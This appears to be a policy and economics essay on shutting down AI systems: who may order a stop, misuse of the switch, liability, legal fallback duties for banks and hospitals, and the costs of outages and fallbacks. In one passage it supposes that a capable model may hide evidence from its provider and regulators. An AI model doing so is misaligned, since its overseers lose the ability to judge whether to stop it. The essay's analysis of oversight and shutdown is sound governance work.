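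Governments can act quickly when the law allows it. In the United States, a workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the labor secretary has to ask a court for an order. The environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, if going to court first is impracticable. The June directive took effect within hours, but with no published finding to justify it. The slowest step may be learning that something is wrong, which depends on what the company reports.

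Companies have better information but weaker incentives to order a stop. If the bank has no substitute for its agent, it should stop the agent when the chance of danger is above 10%. But if the bank would bear only a quarter of the loss, it will wait until the chance reaches 40%.

A regulator, by contrast, may order a stop too early. If an official would be blamed for a disaster but bears only a tenth of the harm from an outage, she will order a stop when the chance of disaster is just 1%. Giving the power to either party alone therefore biases the decision.

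Thierer also fears that companies would do only what the government requires instead of competing on safety. That could happen, although the requirement to be able to shut a model down adds to other safety work rather than replacing it. His argument is stronger against a detailed list of approved methods than against this requirement.

The provider understands its model best, but it profits from keeping the model running. A capable model may also hide evidence from both the provider and the regulator. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence needed to justify a stop. In June, such access might have allowed someone other than the two parties to judge how serious the bypass was.

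Perez wants companies and a public authority to share the power to stop agentic systems. Every company that controls part of a system would have to maintain a way to stop that part. The public authority would have emergency power over the underlying infrastructure, such as cloud services, which would help if a provider refused to act or couldn't. But halting a shared server also cuts off customers who have nothing to do with the danger, so the authority should turn to the provider or deployer first whenever there is time.

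### Misuse and attacks on the switch

Anyone who can stop a service can do so without good reason. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. London's railway byelaws punish people who use an alarm "without reasonable cause". Washington's transit authority tried to prevent pranks by not telling riders about its escalator stop buttons. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled him.

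The bank can avoid this choice by letting more people make small stops. Any contact-centre worker might be allowed to suspend refunds for 15 minutes, while only the duty manager could stop the whole agent. At the usual rate of 60 refunds an hour, a false alarm from the contact centre would then delay only about 15 customers.

Government misuse is harder to prevent, and Thierer thinks a federal kill switch is more likely to be misused than used well. An official who doesn't have to publish reasons could favour one company over another, or stop a model because of the content of its output. The Kill Switch Act's proportionality requirement and list of triggers would limit this more than the vaguer standards in the FRONTIER Act and California's recommendations would.

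An attacker might also take over the switch. The Triton malware attacked safety controllers, and a shutdown system for a widely used model would likewise be a target for anyone who wanted to disable the services that depend on the model. The Kill Switch Act would not give officials access to companies' servers, so an intruder in a government network couldn't shut down a model directly but could still forge an order. Companies would need a way to verify orders under pressure, such as a digital signature and a call to a number agreed in advance.

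### Appeals and liability

An appeal can come too late to undo the damage from a mistaken stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. In 2013 an appeals court held that this was not contempt, since the lower court had blocked only the first ban. Meanwhile rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico, and permits for deepwater drilling fell by about 71%, according to a study that Perez cites. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

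A mistaken order would harm AI services sooner. If one stopped the bank's agent, 144,000 payments would arrive before a judge could hear the case the next day. An emergency order could instead expire after a few days unless the regulator published its evidence and an independent body renewed the order. The regulator could still act at once, but it could not keep a service closed indefinitely on evidence nobody else had seen. It would have to show some details, such as instructions for a bypass, only to the reviewing body.

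The AI laws that require a means of stopping a system leave open who is liable for a wrongful stop. Providers would hesitate to stop a dangerous model if they had to compensate every customer for a false alarm, but with no liability at all they would have less reason to avoid needless stops or help customers prepare a substitute. A possible middle course, based on the London byelaw, is to exempt a company from liability if it had reasonable cause to stop the system, even if the danger turns out not to be real. The bank would then bear its own losses.

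Inside the bank, the blame may fall on the duty manager, who could be criticized for stopping a harmless agent at 3 a.m. or for letting a dangerous one run until morning. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system without real control over it. If the bank's executives have set the threshold in writing beforehand and given the duty manager the authority to act on it, she can show that she followed their decision, whether or not the alert was a false alarm.

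## Duties to keep services running without the AI

An official who can order a model shut down will hesitate if hospitals and banks have nothing to replace it with. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, so every hospital without a fallback would have been a reason to leave a dangerous model running. Perez notes that the same concern applies to the backup clause in the AI Kill Switch Act. That clause also covers only the company that operates the model, so it wouldn't require the hypothetical bank to have a backup ready.

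The bank may also have too little reason to prepare a substitute voluntarily. Suppose a substitute costs $1 million a year and the bank has to stop its agent once every two years. Each stop costs $4 million without the substitute and $400,000 with it, so the substitute saves an average of $1.8 million a year, more than it costs. But if customers and merchants bear three quarters of the cost of a stop, the bank saves only $450,000 a year, less than it would spend on the substitute. A rival that goes without one can also charge less. A legal duty would make all the banks pay to prepare, so none would gain by going without.

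Providers have a similar incentive to retire older models too soon, because much of the harm falls on their customers and the people those customers serve.

### Impact tolerances and backup power

British financial regulators already require firms to prepare for disruption, whatever its cause. A firm has to identify its important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, meaning the longest or largest disruption it judges bearable. It then has to list everything each service depends on and show that it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario. Shelby reports that these obligations took full effect in 2025 and that the Financial Conduct Authority applies them to AI as to any other technology.

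Suppose the bank decides that no held payment may wait more than two hours. If the agent stops and the old fraud rules settle 85% of payments, the queue for the 30 reviewers grows by 300 an hour. After four hours the queue holds 1,200 payments, a new payment will wait two hours, and the bank is about to breach its tolerance.

Calculations like this are the main benefit of the British rules. The rules' weakness is that the firm chooses both the tolerance and the scenarios. A bank that tests for a three-hour outage will pass, but the withdrawal of June 2026 lasted more than two weeks. A taskforce of British authorities and financial firms has published two AI scenarios for firms to use in their tests. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to Parliament from a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says both concern attackers who use AI. As described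 there, neither covers the sudden loss of a model that firms depend on.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It treats an AI system that supports a financial service as information technology, so firms must manage its risks, test its resilience, report incidents and control their dependence on outside suppliers.

Hospital power standards are more exact. In the United States, the National Fire Protection Association's code for health care facilities requires emergency power to reach life-safety and critical-care circuits within 10 seconds of a failure, and allows longer for less urgent equipment. Because the code specifies both the circuits and the time, an inspector can check whether a hospital complies. But the code covers only electricity, so a hospital that complies may still be unable to set medication doses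 if the AI system that calculates them stops.

Australia's financial supervisor has been more explicit about AI. In an April letter to banks, insurers and pension funds, APRA (2026) wrote that where AI supports critical operations, "credible fallback processes are required". The EU's AI Act is much weaker on this point. Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup plans.

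| Rule | Who checks | Who sets the minimum level of service | Must the service work without any AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK impact tolerances | The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and insurers | The firm | No, a second AI model can be the substitute |
| DORA | National financial regulators | Mostly the firm | No |
| APRA's letter | APRA | The firm | Not expressly, but critical operations need a credible fallback |
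| US hospital power code | State inspectors and accrediting bodies | The code | No, it concerns only electricity |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | National market surveillance authorities | Nobody | No |

### Suppliers that many firms share

Each bank might have a sound plan to move to a second provider, but the plans could still fail if every bank carried them out at the same time. A bank can't see this risk on its own because it doesn't know what the others have planned.

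The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical suppliers could threaten financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). A 2023 law let the Treasury designate such suppliers as *critical third parties*. Regulators can demand information from a designated company, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for the services it supplies to the financial sector. The first four designations, which cover companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups, took effect on July 13, 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

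Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had described British financial firms as "overly reliant" on a few American companies for AI and cloud services (Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026)). The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Breeden replied that an AI provider could qualify if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability.

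Regulating the cloud company doesn't make up for leaving out the model's provider. The withdrawal of June 2026 came from an American order, not a cloud failure, so a regulator that had inspected only the servers would have learned nothing about that risk. Designating Anthropic wouldn't have prevented the order, but it would have let British regulators ask beforehand what the company had arranged for its financial customers.

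The bank also keeps its own duties when a supplier is designated. The UK Government states that firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, so the bank can't treat a regulated supplier as a substitute for a fallback.

### A five-step framework for firms

Shelby thinks many firms have overlooked these duties because they treat AI mainly as a question of trustworthiness. One department checks whether a model is accurate, fair and well documented, while another plans for disruptions, and the two rarely share a list of systems. An AI system can therefore pass every check in the first department and still be a single point of failure that the second doesn't know about. His AI Resilience Framework proposes five steps for including AI in disruption plans.

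The firm first maps its AI systems, including those inside products it has bought, to the services that depend on them. The bank may not know that its contact centre's complaint-recording software runs on the same provider's model as its agent. If that provider fails, the bank loses both the agent and one of its ways of learning that something is wrong.

In the second step, the firm ranks each system by its *criticality*, which is how much an important service depends on it, and its *substitutability*, which is how easily the firm could continue without it. A system is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, *degradable* if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI process within its impact tolerance, and *irreducible* if neither is possible. Combining criticality and substitutability gives four tiers, shown here with examples from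 the bank.

| Tier | Criticality and substitutability | Recommended treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, irreducible | Assurance from the provider, an exit plan, the board's attention, and work to make a substitute possible | The agent, if the bank has scrapped its old fraud rules |
| 2 | High, degradable or substitutable | A tolerance for running without the AI, and regular rehearsals | The agent, with adequate rules and reviewers ready |
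| 3 | Low, irreducible | Monitoring, so that critical services don't come to depend on it unnoticed | A tool that searches years of recorded calls for new kinds of complaint |
| 4 | Low, substitutable | Ordinary monitoring | A tool that drafts meeting notes |

The ranking depends on the tolerance, which the firm sets for itself. With a two-hour tolerance and rules that settle 85% of payments, the bank can't get through a day without its agent, so the agent belongs in Tier 1. If the bank raised the tolerance to 12 hours, it could just get through the day, and the agent would move to Tier 2 even though the bank would be no better prepared. Shelby suggests replacing the three classes with a score for the time and effort a substitution would take, which would be harder to manipulate.

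The third step is to set tolerances for wrong output as well as for outages. Shelby recommends testing a running model on cases with known answers and starting the fallback when its accuracy drops below a set level. The bank could give its agent 500 past payments a day. If the agent normally gets five wrong, the bank might treat 15 errors, or 3%, as a failure. This test would reveal a failure sooner than the reviewers' weekly sample, but old cases can't show whether the agent is missing a new type of fraud.

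The bank also has to know how often the fallback is wrong. If the old rules make the wrong decision on 4% of payments, switching to them when the agent's error rate reaches 3% would make the service worse. If the only problem is lost accuracy, the bank should wait until the agent is doing worse than the rules would, but it should stop the agent sooner if it suspects an attack or misalignment.

Monitoring is harder when a firm uses an outside provider's model, because the provider may change it without notice. Shelby does not settle whether the provider or the firm should be responsible for detecting a decline in performance. The taskforce that wrote the two attack scenarios has also published a framework for dividing responsibility, but Breeden describes it as covering security risks, which leaves out ordinary losses of accuracy.

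The fourth step is to prepare the fallback and keep it staffed and practised. If a firm discovers that a listed fallback wouldn't work, Shelby wants the firm to treat this as a serious finding and rank the system as irreducible, regardless of the system's entry in the register.

The last step is to add up everything that depends on each provider. Suppose one provider's model runs the bank's fraud agent, its customer-service assistant and its checks on new customers' documents. If the fallback plans for all three services rely on the same 30 trained staff, the bank can carry out only one plan when the provider fails, even if each looks adequate on its own.

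Shelby recommends putting a common layer of software between services and models, and avoiding features that only one provider offers, so that providers are easier to replace. Anthropic's built-in switch to an older model is one such feature. It would save the bank work in handling refusals but make Anthropic harder to replace.

Shelby reports no trial of the proposed framework in a real firm, so there is no evidence yet that two teams would put the same system in the same tier, or that firms that follow the steps cope better with disruption. The first and last steps are still useful, since a bank can use them to find a forgotten dependency or a double-counted reviewer without deciding which tier any system belongs in.

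### A minimum service set by law

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services running while an AI system is stopped. They would have to provide only a defined minimum rather than normal service, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. Each sector would have its own rules because the harm from an interruption differs between sectors.

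He argues that no existing continuity law imposes such a duty. That seems right for the American rules he cites on health data, the power grid and banking, but it is too strong for Britain and Australia. A British bank already has to keep its important services within tolerance when an AI system fails, and in Australia APRA expects a credible fallback. In those countries, his proposal would add a minimum set by law rather than by the firm.

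A rule for card payments might require banks to decide flagged payments under £100 within an hour, but allow them to hold larger ones until the next day. The bank could comply by using its old fraud rules for the small payments and its 30 reviewers for the rest, as long as no more than 600 larger payments are flagged an hour. This would cost much less than full manual service, which would need 300 reviewers at a time. The hospital power code similarly requires the most important circuits to be restored first.

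The proposal leaves several questions open, including how long the minimum service must last. Perez calls for "AI-independent" fallbacks, which suggests that a second model wouldn't be enough. This requirement is stricter than necessary for an outage at one provider, because a competitor's model would often work better than an old rule-based system. It makes more sense if the problem could affect many models at once. A reasonable compromise would be to let the bank use any substitute for most of its service but require it to be able to deliver the legal minimum without AI.

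He also wants the supervising authority to have its own continuity plan, so that it can act without the systems it may order stopped. Breeden reports that the Bank of England has already given AI assistants to its staff and is exploring the use of language models in supervision. If its supervisors came to rely on a model to read firms' incident reports, they would lose that help when they had to deal with a failure of that same model.

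Only the provider can keep an older model available and give notice of changes, so a duty on deployers can't secure everything they need. Scher's proposal put the duty on providers. The bank can get some of the same protection by contract, but APRA found that contracts with AI suppliers often lacked specific terms on model updates and notice of incidents. A small bank has little power to demand such terms from a large provider, which is an argument for requiring them by law.

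### Objections to a duty

A mandate can be especially expensive for small firms because some fallback costs are the same at any size. If a substitute model costs $1 million a year, a bank that reviews 6,000 payments an hour spends about 2 cents on each, while a firm that reviews 60 an hour would spend about $1.90. But the small firm could instead have three people take over all its reviews, each handling 20 payments an hour, which would not be feasible for the large bank. A rule that sets the minimum service and lets firms choose the method therefore does less harm to small firms than one that requires a standby model.

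Regulators can also exempt low-risk uses from stricter controls. Singapore's central bank issued AI guidelines for financial firms in October 2026. Basic policies are enough for uses where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, such as proofreading emails. Credit decisions need stricter controls (The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*). Firms have until October 2027 to meet the first requirements and another year to meet the rest (The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

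Cautious firms would probably lose least from a duty to keep services running without AI. A bank that kept the rules and reviewers it used before AI already meets most of the duty, and its less careful rivals would have to catch up. The hardest case is a new firm that built its service around AI and has no older process to fall back on. A strict requirement could keep it out of the market, though that may be the right result if people would depend on the service for their safety.

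Paper compliance is a more serious problem. In late 2025 APRA examined a group of large Australian banks, insurers and pension trustees. Most recognised that existing standards applied to AI, but few had put the necessary governance into practice, shown robust contingency plans, or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. Some relied heavily on one provider for several uses. The finding shows that a general duty to manage risk can exist for some time without producing working fallbacks. APRA gives no counts and looked only at large firms, so the finding can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

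One remedy is to specify a result that someone can observe, as the hospital power code does. An inspector can't easily judge whether a bank's fallback is "credible", but she can ask the bank to switch off its agent and see whether the bank decides the small payments within an hour. Naming a responsible person may help too. Shelby points out that under British rules, the senior manager accountable for an important service is also accountable for the AI within it.

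Having a substitute might also encourage the bank to give the agent more authority. The substitute lowers the cost of stopping the agent, but the bank would still lose $40 million if it left a dangerous agent running. If the bank felt safer and doubled the agent's authority, that loss might rise to $80 million. With a 5% chance of such a failure each year, the added loss would average $2 million a year, more than the $1.8 million that the substitute saves.

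This objection assumes that firms without a fallback are cautious about deploying AI, but APRA's findings give little sign of that. The firms it examined were moving from internal tools to ones that customers use, and were trying AI in loan processing and fraud detection, although few had tested a way to replace their AI provider. Without a duty to maintain a fallback, firms would therefore probably still deploy AI boldly, but with no backup. A better safeguard is to limit the agent's authority to tasks the fallback can take over. If the bank wanted its agent to handle mortgage applications as well, it would first have to show that it could keep a minimum mortgage service running without the agent.

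## What fallbacks cost and how the cost is measured

The bank pays *standing costs* for its fallback whether or not anyone uses it, and *activation costs* each time the fallback stops the agent. A false alarm costs as much as a justified stop but prevents no loss.

In an invented example, a bank's standing costs come to $1 million a year. The bank might spend $260,000 on keeping ten processors idle, $300,000 on having reviewers on call, $60,000 on the reviewers' weekly practice, and $380,000 on engineers who maintain the old fraud rules and check them after each change to the payment system. Nearly three quarters of the total is pay, so a bank that budgeted only for computers would miss most of the cost.

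Activation costs are harder to see because switching to the fallback may account for only a small part of them. Suppose a one-day stop costs $400,000 when the fallback works. The bank handles 144,000 payments that day. If the fallback gets 4% of them wrong instead of the agent's usual 1%, it makes 4,320 extra mistakes, which cost about $260,000 at $60 each. Another $100,000 might be lost output, such as fees on purchases that customers abandon while the bank holds their payments. The other $40,000, a tenth of the total, is the cost of switching, including overtime, messages to merchants and checks before the agent returns.

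### The yearly sum

Over a year, the bank's total cost is

*K = S + (r + f)C + mL*

Here *S* is the standing cost, *r* the number of stops in response to a real danger, *f* the number of false alarms, and *C* the average cost of a stop. In the last term, *m* is the number of dangers that the bank fails to stop in time and *L* is the loss from each. The table leaves out that term and compares three cases, in millions of dollars a year.

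| | No fallback | Fallback, same number of stops | Fallback, more stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing cost | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stops per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Cost of each stop | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cost of all stops | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

If the bank stops its agent once every two years, the fallback saves $1.8 million a year on stops and easily pays for itself. But a bank that can stop its agent cheaply will act on weaker warnings, and might stop it three times a year. The fallback would then save only $0.8 million a year on stops, less than the bank spends on readiness. Leaving disasters aside, the fallback pays for itself only if the bank makes fewer than 2.5 stops a year.

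Including the cost of disasters can reverse this result. With three stops a year, the fallback leaves the bank $0.2 million worse off annually, but a dangerous agent left running would cost it $40 million. The fallback therefore breaks even if it prevents one such disaster every 200 years.

The bank doesn't control how often it has to switch. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that leading AI services in the United States had 51 major disruption days in the first three months of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla, a company that tracks network performance, counted days when user complaints exceeded ten times a service's normal volume. These counts don't measure how long the failures lasted or what they cost.

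The figures in the table also depend on the fallback working. If it fails in one stop out of ten, and the bank bears the full $4 million each time it does, the average cost of a stop rises from $400,000 to $760,000. This could easily happen to a bank that falls back on a competing provider, because both providers may fail at once. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages at about the same time, most of them lasting two to three hours, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. An xAI data centre had failed, and Anthropic rents computing power from the same group. Some observers suspected that users switching from those two services had then overloaded OpenAI's.

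### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT gave economists their first chance to measure what people lose when a chatbot becomes unavailable. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban at the end of March over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for four weeks. Researchers compared programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They subtracted the change in those countries from the change in Italy, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

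Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 professional users within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The study's other measures of output showed no clear fall.

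A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper with a study of more than 36,000 users. It covered four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no overall change in output. Routine work did decline, as the daily chance that a user closed an issue (a reported bug or request) fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%. Less experienced programmers became more productive for a few days, perhaps because they no longer had to find and correct ChatGPT's mistakes.

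The study can't show what happens when people lose all AI, because GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, was still available in Italy, and so were other chatbots. Many Italians also looked for software that disguised their location.

In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, counting new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes. Italian output was 6.4% lower during the ban, plus or minus about four percentage points, and returned to normal afterwards. The loss was greatest among less experienced programmers, the group that had gained in the other study. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to capture the effect because software projects take weeks. But their weekly estimates show falls of about 8% in the first week, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth, which doesn't establish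 whether the loss grows with time.

The loss appears larger when measured by share prices. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms with greater exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed firms by about 9% during the ban. Using a different comparison, a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova gives a gap of 5.5% over 20 trading days between portfolios of high- and low-exposure firms. Neither figure can be read as the cost of four weeks without ChatGPT, because investors may have feared years of restrictions.

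All these results are now mainly of historical interest, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy banned it and few organisations had rebuilt their work around it. By 2025 the research organisation METR had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. Its *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that significantly more programmers refused to join its latest experiment for this reason. An experiment that loses the people who depend most on AI will underestimate how much an outage reduces productivity.

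### Outages and the withdrawal of Fable 5

ChatGPT's outages provide many short tests of what happens when people lose access to an AI system, because they begin without warning and usually have nothing to do with what users are doing. Singapore Management University reports that its researchers found stock trading volume fell by about 10% of its average during outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared five-minute intervals and found that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The fall remained after excluding outages shorter than half an hour and days with company news.

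This is good evidence that investors use ChatGPT, but not that they lose money without it. Some will trade an hour later, and some may be better off not trading. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) also uses outages to support its estimate that hedge funds with generative AI earn an extra 3–5% a year. That estimate doesn't give the cost of an outage either, since a fund may use AI mainly for research that can wait a few hours.

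The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a closer test of a fallback, because most of its users had a good substitute. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 on GitHub before the 19-day suspension with 8,908 who had used only other models, chiefly Opus 4.8. The share of the first group's proposed code changes that named Fable 5 fell from 82% before the suspension to less than 1% during it, when 75% named Opus 4.8.

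Hua measured the share of proposed changes that were merged into a project within seven days. With Fable 5 available, the share was 1.4 percentage points higher than during the suspension, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The programmers proposed about as many changes a day during the suspension as before Fable 5's release. Fable 5 had scored almost 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, so the gap between two models' test scores can be a poor guide to how much less work will get done after a switch.

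The study is the best evidence that a substitute can keep the loss small in ordinary programming when another model is ready, but it doesn't show that every withdrawal does little harm. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for firms to build services on it. The programmers already got about 93% of their changes accepted before its release, which left little room for a better model to raise that rate. They also merged most of their changes themselves (95% in a sample of 2,019), so a merge shows that a programmer considered the work finished, but not that it was good or quick.

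Output counts also miss burdens that people absorb themselves. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work without language models for four days. Some participants postponed or abandoned tasks, accepted worse writing or worked overtime. The study can't show how large these effects are, because it had only ten participants, all volunteers who knew about the test in advance. But it does suggest that a bank should record delayed or abandoned work, lower quality and overtime during an outage. If its reviewers work through the night, the number of payments reviewed may look normal despite the strain on staff.

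The choice of measure can also change the estimate almost threefold. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* analysed more than 100,000 programmers and found that AI tools increased the number of saved code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. If losing AI undid these gains, saved changes would fall by 64%, projects by 33% and releases by 23%. The bank should therefore choose a measure that matters to its customers, such as correct decisions made on time.

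### The value of lost load

Electricity planners also have to choose between paying for spare capacity and accepting interruptions. They use the *value of lost load*, which is the cost of failing to supply one unit of electricity to customers who want it. Researchers can estimate it by asking customers what they would pay to avoid a power cut, dividing a firm's output by the electricity it uses, or looking at what people spend on generators. These methods often give different results. For example, people usually demand more compensation for a power cut than they would pay to prevent it.

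In 2013 the British government used the value of lost load to set a reliability standard for the national power supply. It put that value at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour, and the cost of keeping new generating capacity available at about £47,000 per megawatt a year. Dividing the cost by the value gives 2.8 hours a year. Extra capacity was therefore worth buying only if, without it, supply would fall short of demand for about three hours a year or more.

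The bank can do the same calculation. Its fallback reduces the cost of a one-day stop by $3.6 million, or $150,000 an hour. Dividing the $1 million standing cost by $150,000 shows that the fallback is worth keeping if the bank expects to need it for more than about 6.7 hours a year. One day-long stop every two years exceeds that threshold, since it averages 12 hours a year.

A single value hides large differences between customers and times of day. An hour without card payments costs more on a Saturday in December than on a Tuesday night, and an average across all users of a model would combine hospitals with people writing party invitations. Providers could learn more by offering a discount to customers who agree to lose service first in a shortage, as some electricity suppliers do. Customers who refused would show that they valued continuity more than the discount. This would help when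 a provider withdraws a model and lacks the capacity to move everyone to an older one.

### Estimates for large outages

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. According to *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (Khaleej Times, 2026), the update required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. The failure disrupted services unrelated to security, just as an AI outage can stop a firm's other work.

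A simple way to estimate the loss from such an outage is to multiply the number of affected organisations by the hours lost, the revenue or wages per hour, and the share of work that stopped, then subtract the value of work and sales that people make up later. Errors in the first four numbers multiply, so if each could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the highest product would be about 26 times the lowest.

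Published estimates of outage losses vary widely. International Business Times Australia's *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* puts the CrowdStrike loss at $5 billion to $10 billion. For an Amazon cloud outage in October 2025, it gives direct losses of $38 million to $581 million. It also gives $581 million as the combined loss from failures at three companies, so that number deserves little weight.

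The Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, estimated that an outage of Microsoft's email, meeting and AI services in November 2026 cost about $7 billion and affected 420 million people, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). That is about $17 a person. The consultancy's figures for the North American blackout of 2003 come to about $214 a person, adjusted for inflation. The comparison is rough because the outages differed in length, but it shows that a total cost is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were affected and which service they lost. The Microsoft estimate also doesn't separate the cost of losing AI from the cost of losing email.

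Surveys of companies cover more kinds of cost but depend on what managers remember and are willing to report. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, estimated that downtime and degraded service cost the world's 2,000 largest companies an average of $300 million a year each. Help Net Security's *Downtime has become a $600 billion business problem* (2026) reports that these companies average 60 incidents a year, which works out at $5 million per incident. The $300 million includes $51 million in fines and $40 million in ransom payments. A bank that stopped its own agent would pay no ransom, so it can use the survey as a checklist of costs but not as an estimate of its own total.

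### Costs that continue after the stop

An estimate that ends when service returns can miss much of the cost. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the American government lifted its ban on deepwater drilling in October 2010, but it approved the first permit for the type of drilling it had halted only at the end of February 2011. Some rigs had already left the Gulf of Mexico, and owners who move a rig usually commit it to work elsewhere. An estimate covering only the ban would miss the delay in permits and the loss of rigs.

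The ban was only one cause of the delay, because the government also introduced stricter safety rules that would have slowed permits even without the ban. To isolate the ban's effect, researchers would need to compare the Gulf with a region that had similar geology and oil prices but no ban, and few such regions exist. Researchers studying an AI shutdown would have the same difficulty if regulators changed the rules before the system was restarted.

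For the bank, a merchant who moves to another payment company is the equivalent of a departing rig. If a long outage drives away merchants who bring in $1 million of profit a year, and they stay away for three years, the bank loses $3 million after service has returned. Providers can lose users in the same way. In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back, 27% of the code changes in Hua's first group named it, down from 82% before the withdrawal. Some of these programmers may have tried Fable 5 only because it was new, so the withdrawal may not explain the whole fall.

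### Permissible downtime and the order of restoration

The total delay caused by a stop often grows faster than the stop's length. Suppose the bank has no fallback, receives 6,000 payments an hour, and has an agent that can review 8,000 an hour when it returns. After a one-hour stop, 6,000 payments are waiting. Because new payments keep arriving, the agent reduces the queue by only 2,000 an hour and needs three hours to clear it. The payments wait a total of 12,000 hours. A two-hour stop doubles both the size of the queue and the time it lasts, so the total wait quadruples to 48,000 hours. Microsoft's customers experienced a similar delay in November 2026, when restoring access did not immediately clear the backlog of emails.

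Costs can also jump at particular moments, such as when the bank's 30-minute holds lapse, a shop closes for the day, or a customer misses a rent payment. To set the *permissible downtime* for a service, the bank can list these moments and estimate the total cost just before and just after each. If a jump at two hours takes the cost above what the bank can bear, the permissible downtime is less than two hours. Staff have to notice the failure and decide to switch early enough for the fallback to be working within that time.

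The same estimates help the bank decide which service to restore first. Suppose one provider's failure disables three of the bank's services, and a single team has to switch them to their fallbacks one at a time.

| Service | Hours to switch | Loss avoided per hour once switched | Loss avoided per hour ÷ hours to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service assistant | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Payment review | 4 | $150,000 | $37,500 |
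| Document checks for new customers | 2 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

If losses grow steadily, the bank loses the least when the team works from the highest figure in the last column to the lowest. The team should therefore start with the assistant, even though payment review loses three times as much per hour. In that order, the bank loses $814,000 before all three fallbacks are running. If the team started with payment review, the bank would lose $864,000, because the assistant would be down for five hours instead of one.

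A deadline or a dependency can change this order. If payment review can be down for at most four hours, the team has to start with it, because finishing the assistant first would delay payment review until the fifth hour. If payment review can't run without the document checks, those have to come first, even if they save little on their own.

### When one disaster dominates the total

Permissible downtime applies to losses that the bank can estimate from experience, but past losses are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a dangerous agent has a 1% chance each year of causing the $40 million loss. The average loss is $400,000 a year, but ten years of records have a 90% chance of containing no such event, and the bank would then estimate the average as zero. If the records contain one, the estimate is $4 million a year, ten times too high.

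The problem is worse if the loss has no clear upper limit. Suppose every failure costs at least $1 million, and the chance that one costs more than *x* million dollars is (1/*x*)^*α*. A smaller *α* makes extreme losses more likely. The average loss is *α*/(*α* − 1) million dollars if *α* is greater than 1, and infinite if *α* is 1 or less. It is $6 million if *α* is 1.2 and $21 million if *α* is 1.05. Analysts would need data on many large AI failures to tell these values of *α* apart.

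One reason to distrust any single figure for the cost of shutting down AI across an economy is that existing studies measure the loss of one service, mostly among programmers and investors who had alternatives. Multiplying their results by the number of AI users would leave out hospitals, payment systems and the effects of many services failing together. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, calls the costs and drawbacks "enormous" in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* but doesn't give a number.

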